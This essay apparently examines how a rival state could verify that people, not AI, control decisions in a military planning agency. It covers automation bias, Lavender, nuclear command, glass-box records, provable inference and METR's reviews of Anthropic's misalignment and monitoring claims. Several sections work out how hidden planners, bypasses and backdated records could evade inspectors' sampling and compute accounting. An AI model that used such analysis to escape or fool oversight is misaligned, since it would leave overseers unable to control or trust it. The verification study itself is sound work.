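People who approve fewer actions in advance can still supervise more closely. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Inspectors should therefore count how often officials recalled a patrol, as well as how often they refused to sign an order.

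*Automation bias* is people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Much of the best evidence for it comes from medicine, where experts know the task and researchers can establish the right answer. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with help from what they took to be an AI system. The researchers deliberately made the advice wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the advice was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

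Other experiments found a smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, saw an AI estimate, and could then revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one, and in 29 they did the opposite. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so the rate when the AI was wrong must have been higher.

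Agreement with a wrong recommendation does not always mean that the recommendation caused the error. In a randomised trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses, and doctors gave the same wrong answer in 93 of them. Counting all 93 as automation bias would overstate it, because in 81 of them the doctor had also been wrong without assistance. In the other 12, the doctor had switched from right to wrong.

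The doctors can have been right on their own in at most 39 of the 120 cases, so wrong advice coincided with the loss of a correct answer in at least 31% of those cases (12 of 39). Inspectors can borrow this design by asking the maritime officials to record a preference before they see the AI's ranking, so that agreement that existed beforehand isn't counted as deference.

Accountability and the type of task seem to matter too. A 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. The other four all used experts doing work like their own. A few studies of such experts did find bias, but their evidence for it was much weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that the size of the bias appears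 to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. An official who must answer for a collision at sea may be more careful than Anthropic's testers were.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known dispute about whether people really decide concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it marked up to 37,000 of them as suspected militants.

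According to these officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and judged the system about 90% accurate. The army then allowed officers to adopt the system's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and that he added nothing except "a stamp of approval".

At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the 10% error rate held across the list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants. A check that the target was male would catch only the women among them, so by this account human approval of every target did almost nothing to correct the machine's errors.

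The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. That requirement gives analysts formal authority, but the officers were describing what they and their colleagues did in practice. Still, six anonymous witnesses cannot establish how common 20-second reviews were. Logs of how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they removed would resolve much of the disagreement, but the military has not published any.

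Kahn and colleagues side with the military on the main point. Citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, they say in a footnote that the claim about decisions in seconds was likely incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had chosen to accept. They do not set out the evidence, so the footnote does not settle the matter. But it does identify a decision that the argument about 20 seconds tends to obscure, which is how high a person's score had to be before the system marked them. A lower threshold would have put thousands more people on the list. The commander who set the threshold may have had more influence on who died than any officer who approved names.

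The maritime agency could have a similar arrangement. Suppose the officials approve a rule that patrols will stop any fishing boat if the AI estimates at least an 80% chance that it works for the rival's navy. Whether the officials then review each boat for 20 seconds or 20 minutes, the number stopped will depend mostly on that threshold. Inspectors should find out who set it, what alternatives that person saw, and whether anyone has changed it since.

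### AI-assisted targeting since 2024

The United States has since used AI to select targets on a large scale. Kahn and colleagues describe Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and helps staff identify targets. Before 2026, an American corps using it matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

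These figures measure speed and staffing, not how often commanders rejected a proposal. An inspecting state would want to know how often they did, because if 20 people do the work of 2,000, each is responsible for 100 times as much of the result. That is harmless if the software has taken over the clerical work and left people more time for judgement, but dangerous if it has also reduced the time they spend on judgement.

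Kahn and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments on future officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, some of it wrong, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. The cadets changed their answer 14% of the time and the comparison group 23%. Some changes corrected a mistake, so the gap does not measure automation bias directly, but the researchers concluded that the cadets were better at judging how far to trust the AI.

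Kahn and colleagues think that military education and familiarity with AI may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. Skill at the task is another plausible reason. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. The comparison group managed 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing lose little by taking advice. The maritime officials are worse off than the cadets because they get no practice rounds with known answers. A host could change that by showing its officials old plans whose outcomes it knows, and inspectors could ask for the scores.

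Better AI may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation errors when the system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. After 50 sound recommendations in a row, an official has little reason to read the next one closely.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but China had not. The Lima statement is the closest two rivals have come to telling each other how they divide decisions between people and machines.

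In the terms of an open agency, the Lima wording covers only the selector. It leaves open whether AI may draw up the options, judge whether a warning of attack is genuine, or decide which warnings reach the leader. In 2022 the United States had gone further, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. Under the Lima wording, a leader could keep full control of the decision while seeing only one AI-generated assessment and one recommended response. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and detecting it and briefing the leader would use up much of that time.

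Neither government has published a way for the other to check the commitment, and most of the methods described above would not work. No approval record exists, because no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. A seeded test would mean feeding a false warning into a live command system, which could start a war. Governments also guard these systems very closely. One state could invite the other to watch an exercise in which the leader declines to launch, but the refusal would be easy to stage.

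The commitment may be credible even without inspection, because few leaders would want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war, whatever their intentions towards the other country. For the same reason, the other country can learn little about those intentions from the commitment. It is more useful as a shared rule that each government can cite when its own forces propose more automation.

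Later steps have not added verification. In December 2024 a defence act made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. This covers the execution of the decision more clearly than the advice behind it. A year later the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command and control, without American support. In February 2026, at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, the United States and China declined to join a non-binding declaration that affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons.

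The two governments could make the Lima statement more informative without exposing their command systems. Each could tell the other how many people must confirm a warning before it reaches the leader, and whether any of them sees the sensor data before seeing the AI's assessment. The other side could not verify the answers, but it would know which claims to test if one of the systems failed in public.

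## Looking for decisions made outside the visible system

Inspectors could see every evaluator and official in the maritime agency pass every test even if the host's navy took its orders from somewhere else. The naval staff might have a second AI system that writes plans only for them, or the president and an admiral might decide over dinner and keep no record.

Outsiders can easily miss a second system. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an unreleased internal model, "Model 2", which the company has no plans to ship. Testing Anthropic's public models would not have revealed it. Anthropic volunteered this information, but a host trying to hide a second system would not.

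Some bypasses are legitimate. A patrol boat under fire can't wait for the next monthly menu before shooting back. The host should therefore declare its exceptions in advance, such as self-defence, rescues and emergency orders from the president, and report how often it uses them. If three of a month's 100 orders go through the emergency route, it is probably an exception, but if 40 do, the host is using it as a second planning system.

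### Tracing actions back to plans

Inspectors looking for a bypass should start with what the ships did and trace it back through the records to a plan. Suppose the inspecting state's coastguard films a host patrol boat using a water cannon on a trawler. Inspectors ask for the order behind it, the plan the order carried out, and the evaluators' and officials' verdicts on that plan. They check that the plan allowed water cannon and that the officials chose it before the incident. If there is no order, the boat's commander may have acted alone. If there is an order but no plan behind it, that suggests someone higher up bypassed the system.

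The rival state should also trace the chosen plans forward to see whether they were carried out. If the officials chose 12 plans last year and the coastguard carried out only five, something else was guiding the coastguard for much of the year.

A random sample catches habitual bypassing quickly. If 10% of actions bypass the agency, the chance that 30 randomly chosen actions include at least one such case is

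1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

If all 30 trace back properly, inspectors can say with 95% confidence that the bypass rate is below about 9.5%. The officials sign about 1,200 orders a year, so if each leads to one action, more than 100 actions could still have bypassed the agency. If 1% of actions bypassed it, a sample of 30 would have a 26% chance of including one, and inspectors would need to trace about 265 of the 1,200 to raise that chance to 95%.

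Vague plans weaken the test further. A plan for the coastguard to "protect national waters as necessary" would cover almost anything it did. If 10% of actions bypass the system, and loose wording gives each of these a 60% chance of matching an approved plan, only 4% of actions match no plan. The chance of catching at least one in a sample of 30 then falls from 96% to 71%. Inspectors should count an action as traced only if the plan specifies the kind of act, the area and the dates.

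They should also check some kinds of action more thoroughly than others. Suppose the year's 1,200 actions include 12 boardings of foreign vessels, and three of those bypassed the agency. A random sample of 30 actions would have only a 7% chance of including any of the three. They would do better to trace all 12 boardings and sample the routine patrols.

The inspecting state can pick actions that its own ships and satellites observed, so the host cannot leave them off the list. But asking about a submarine's movements would tell the host that its rival had tracked the submarine. If inspectors instead sample from the host's own list, they depend on that list being complete, and even an honest organisation can omit things by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems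 during tests. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. While assembling material for an outside reviewer, it noticed that it had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. These contained a fourth incident, which sampling from the first set could not have found. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

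A sample of actions can't include a single decisive act that hasn't happened yet. If the host's leaders intend to use the agency for everything except a first strike, inspectors could trace all 1,200 actions and find every one in order. Those leaders would also have a reason to follow the rules strictly on routine patrols, since carelessly bypassing the agency over a fishing boat could give them away.

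### The glass box

Tracing fails if the host can write the records after making the decision. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) addresses this problem for remotely controlled weapons. The same drone may be able to attack under human control or on its own, depending on its software. The paper argues that it is virtually impossible to prove that the software has no autonomous option, and that states would consider the attempt far too intrusive. It proposes checking after an attack whether a human ordered it.

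The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this record, and a sealed device computes a hash of it, the same kind of cryptographic fingerprint the host could use for its monthly files. The device stores the hash with the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box" because everyone knows how its hardware and software work. The console sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records the time of firing. If a command from that console caused the shot, the command's time stamp must be earlier than the weapon's.

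International inspectors visit periodically to download the codes and check the boxes. The codes reveal nothing about the fighting. If someone later questions an attack, the state hands over the original record and the inspectors check that it produces the same code. In *Verification Is Possible*, an updated account, Altmann (2024) suggests that inspectors choose attacks at random or challenge suspicious ones, such as those in which a weapon reacted too quickly for a human to have decided. The state could delay handing over a record until it had lost its military value, which might take months but probably not much more than a year. Altmann expects the cost to be negligible compared with that of the weapons, since armed forces already routinely record remote attacks. But he says that nobody has yet systematically studied how a state might cheat.

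The maritime agency could use the same method for decisions. Glass boxes would record a code when a proposer submits a plan, when each evaluator gives a verdict, when the officials choose, and when headquarters sends the order. Boxes on the patrol boats would record when they sailed and when they used their weapons. If each record included the code of the one before it, the host could not insert a missing approval into the sequence later. Inspectors could then compare the times and see whether a landing came before its approval.

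If a record is short, such as a verdict, a rival that holds its code could compute the codes for "approve plan 83" and "reject plan 83" and see which one matches. The host can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before computing the code and revealing the number only when it opens the record.

The codes cannot show when people actually decided. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult even to prove that a particular person gave a command. If the president decides on Monday to seize the northern reef, the agency could spend the rest of the week producing a plan, five favourable verdicts and a signed choice, all with correct time stamps. Inspectors would be more likely to notice this if they traced preparations as well as actions. If a boat loaded landing equipment on 3 March for a plan that the officials chose on 10 March, that suggests somebody knew the result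 in advance, though the navy may have been preparing for several possible plans.

The boxes also cover only the equipment that carries them. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon. The host would likewise have to register every vessel that could act in the dispute, including any fishing boats that work for its navy.

### Confirming which software is running

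The host could use different evaluators from the ones inspectors test. Altmann makes this point about weapons, where an army could upload an autonomous version of the software soon after an inspection. *Attestation* means checking that a computer is running the declared software.

One form relies on secure areas inside AI chips, which run only code that both sides have approved and keep each side's data hidden from the other. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected minimal versions to be available soon but doubted that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state. A host that owns the building and the chips is that kind of opponent.

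Another form relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. In November 2026 Anthropic and academic partners released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model gave a reply. The operator commits to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without revealing them. Each reply comes with a proof that the committed model produced it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

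The proofs require a lot of computing, but not a prohibitive amount. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests on a model with 400 billion parameters. The initial commitment took 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. The prover then handled about 110 tokens, or fragments of words, per second on one AI processor. Proving took about 72 times as much computing per processor as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens took about 17 seconds.

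A company serving millions of customers could not practically prove every reply this way, but the maritime agency produces only 1,000 verdicts a month. If each evaluator reads a plan of 20,000 words, or roughly 27,000 tokens, and proving time rises in proportion to length, one processor could prove all 1,000 verdicts in about three days. One remaining weakness is that the prototype's team does not promise that its paper, its formally verified protocol and the code that runs all describe the same system.

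A valid proof would show that the declared evaluator rejected the blockade, but not that the navy heeded the rejection or that no other model had approved the blockade somewhere else.

### Accounting for undeclared computing

To rule out a second AI system, inspectors would have to account for the host's other computers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this job into checking how a state uses its known data centres and checking that it has no hidden ones. It describes six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle catch violations without the others.

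Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for covert data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and the data centres may be hard to find. Inspectors would count the chips, install cameras to check that none leave, and have the host log what the chips do. They could then check the log, partly by rerunning some of the declared work, to show that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. The reruns would need a computing site that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve.

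| Method | Readiness | Weakness against a small hidden planner |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Possible immediately, according to Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors visit only the sites they know about |
| Security features in chips | Some already common, but using them for verification poses unsolved problems | Older or smuggled chips may lack them |
| Devices that intercept data between chips | Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready for existing chips in under two years | A hidden machine would not have one |
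| Power meters and other sensors | Unsolved technical problems | A few chips may fall within the margin of error |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable with little preparation | Very few people may know |
| National intelligence | Already in use, and may not need the host's consent | Third parties find the results hard to check |

Baker and colleagues think states could become confident in verification if research makes enough progress, but they expect that until then a determined state could get around the technical layers. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements could be verified even at short notice, given enough political will and physical access, though most of the methods they discuss need years of development.

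That optimism applies to projects much larger than a planning agency's. Baker and colleagues limit their scope to work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, so that verification does not intrude on smaller activities. Scher and Thiergart warn that monitoring may have to cover fairly small data centres, but their example of a small-to-medium site has 5,000 chips. In the FlashProve tests, by comparison, the model ran normally on eight chips.

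The prover's speed and overhead in the same tests imply that eight processors could together handle roughly 63,000 tokens per second. A month's 200 plans, at 27,000 tokens each, would take less than two minutes. Even if drafting, criticism and simulation multiplied the text a thousandfold, the work would take about a day. A stronger model might need more processors, but probably far fewer than thousands. Eight processors are only 0.16% of a site with 5,000, so inspectors whose measurements were accurate to within 1% could overlook six planners of this size in a data centre they had visited and approved.

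One of the more promising technical limits would not stop a hidden planner, which only needs to produce text. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the flow of data into and out of small groups of chips, perhaps 128 at a time. The groups could then not be combined to train a large model, but they could still produce text efficiently.

People are harder for the host to leave out, because someone has to run the second system, read its plans and pass on the orders. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. If each person who knows of a bypass has an independent 5% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one person in a secret planning office of 40 does so is 87%. With only a president and an admiral, it is about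 10%. A loyal staff would lower the 87% figure considerably, especially if reporting to a rival state counted as treason. A neutral body that received reports in confidence might make it easier to come forward.

Interviews can also help reveal private decisions that involve no computer. Inspectors could separately ask a boat's captain, the duty officer at headquarters and the planning office's clerk when each first heard of an operation. If the captain heard of it a week before the officials chose the plan, the inspectors have a reason to look further. But people who know of a secret decision can agree beforehand to give the same false date.

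### How a possible bypass limits the judgement

Suppose that, after all these checks, an inspector is 95% sure that the evaluators and officials have real authority inside the agency, and 60% sure that nothing bypasses the agency. The agency governs the host's actions only if both are true. The inspector can therefore be at most 60% sure that the agency governs those actions, or at most 57% sure if the two questions are independent.

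More testing of the evaluators would hardly help. Raising the 95% figure to 99% would leave the maximum at 60%, whereas raising the 60% figure to 80% would lift the maximum to 80%. Inspectors would do better to spend the time on shipyard logs and interviews with captains, though those with good access to the evaluators may be tempted to keep testing them because that is where they can get results.

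Tracing can raise the 60%, but only up to a point. Suppose the remaining 40% consists of a 20% chance that the host routinely bypasses the agency for 10% of its actions, and a 20% chance that it is saving the bypass for one decisive act. A clean sample of 30 makes the routine bypass very unlikely, since it had only a 4% chance of producing such a result. But a host that is saving its bypass would always produce a clean sample. The inspector's confidence that there is no bypass rises to

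0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20 × 0.04 + 0.20) ≈ 74%.

Tracing every action the host has ever taken could not raise the figure above 75%. To go higher, inspectors would need evidence that could reveal a bypass held in reserve before anyone used it, such as a second planning staff, standing orders for an emergency, or exercises in which naval headquarters acts without the agency.

### Outside reviewers at Anthropic

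No state has let a rival check whether its planning decisions bypass the visible system, but some AI companies have begun to let outsiders inspect their internal oversight. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic chose its reviewer and the two are not rivals.

In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic's report, but found the evidence in the report inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one.

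Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the risk that Anthropic's models might pursue harmful aims of their own. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm, rather than because of the company's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version changed their reasons for this verdict, though not the verdict itself, by persuading them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rival would care about such a change, because a state that holds back only for lack of ability may stop holding back when its ability grows.

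METR had far more access in November, including to extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that greater access does not always settle a question. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained uncertain about how to combine it.

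This time Anthropic used its right to redact and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outside readers therefore have METR's conclusions without much of the evidence behind them. Inspectors who worked for the rival state could tell their government everything they had seen. If the two states used a neutral body, as the host would probably prefer, the rival would be in the same position as METR's readers.

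### Repeat inspections and notice of changes

Even if the agency is genuine and nothing bypasses it today, the host can dismantle it next month. It might do so because its leaders' aims have changed or because a new minister finds the evaluators slow. A single inspection, however thorough, cannot rule this out.

Regular visits on fixed dates leave long gaps. If inspectors come every January, the host can switch the evaluators off in February and have almost a year before anyone looks again. Unannounced visits are better. Suppose there is a one in four chance of a visit in any month, or three visits a year on average. A host that dismantled the agency the day after a visit would have a 58% chance of another visit within three months. But if a landing on the reefs takes only two weeks to prepare, the chance of a visit in that time is about 13%.

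Inspectors who stay on site leave no such gaps. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors in October 2026. According to the same report, they also get company computers and a place to work, and Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. Few defence ministries would let a rival's officials work on site on those terms. A host might accept a small neutral team that could watch the agency and the glass boxes but not read current plans.

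A duty to give notice would be less intrusive. The host could promise its rival 30 days' notice before replacing an evaluator, rewriting the criteria, changing an official's powers or opening a new emergency route. Inspectors would then repeat the tests that the change affected. The host would have to be able to make urgent security repairs to the software first and explain them afterwards. The glass boxes could record an identifying code for the running software every day, and inspectors would check the record for changes that the host had not declared.

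Thirty days' notice is valuable only if the inspecting state can use the time. If it needs 20 days to bring ships back from another coast, it can safely keep them there while the agency is in place. If it needs 60, it would have to keep more of them near the reefs whatever the inspectors reported.

The host could also end the inspections altogether. It might do so because it is preparing to attack, but it might equally do so after a spy scandal or an election. The two governments could agree in advance to keep their armed vessels a set distance from the reefs whenever inspections stopped. The inspecting state would then not have to guess the reason before deciding what to do, and it could use its own radar to check whether the host complied.
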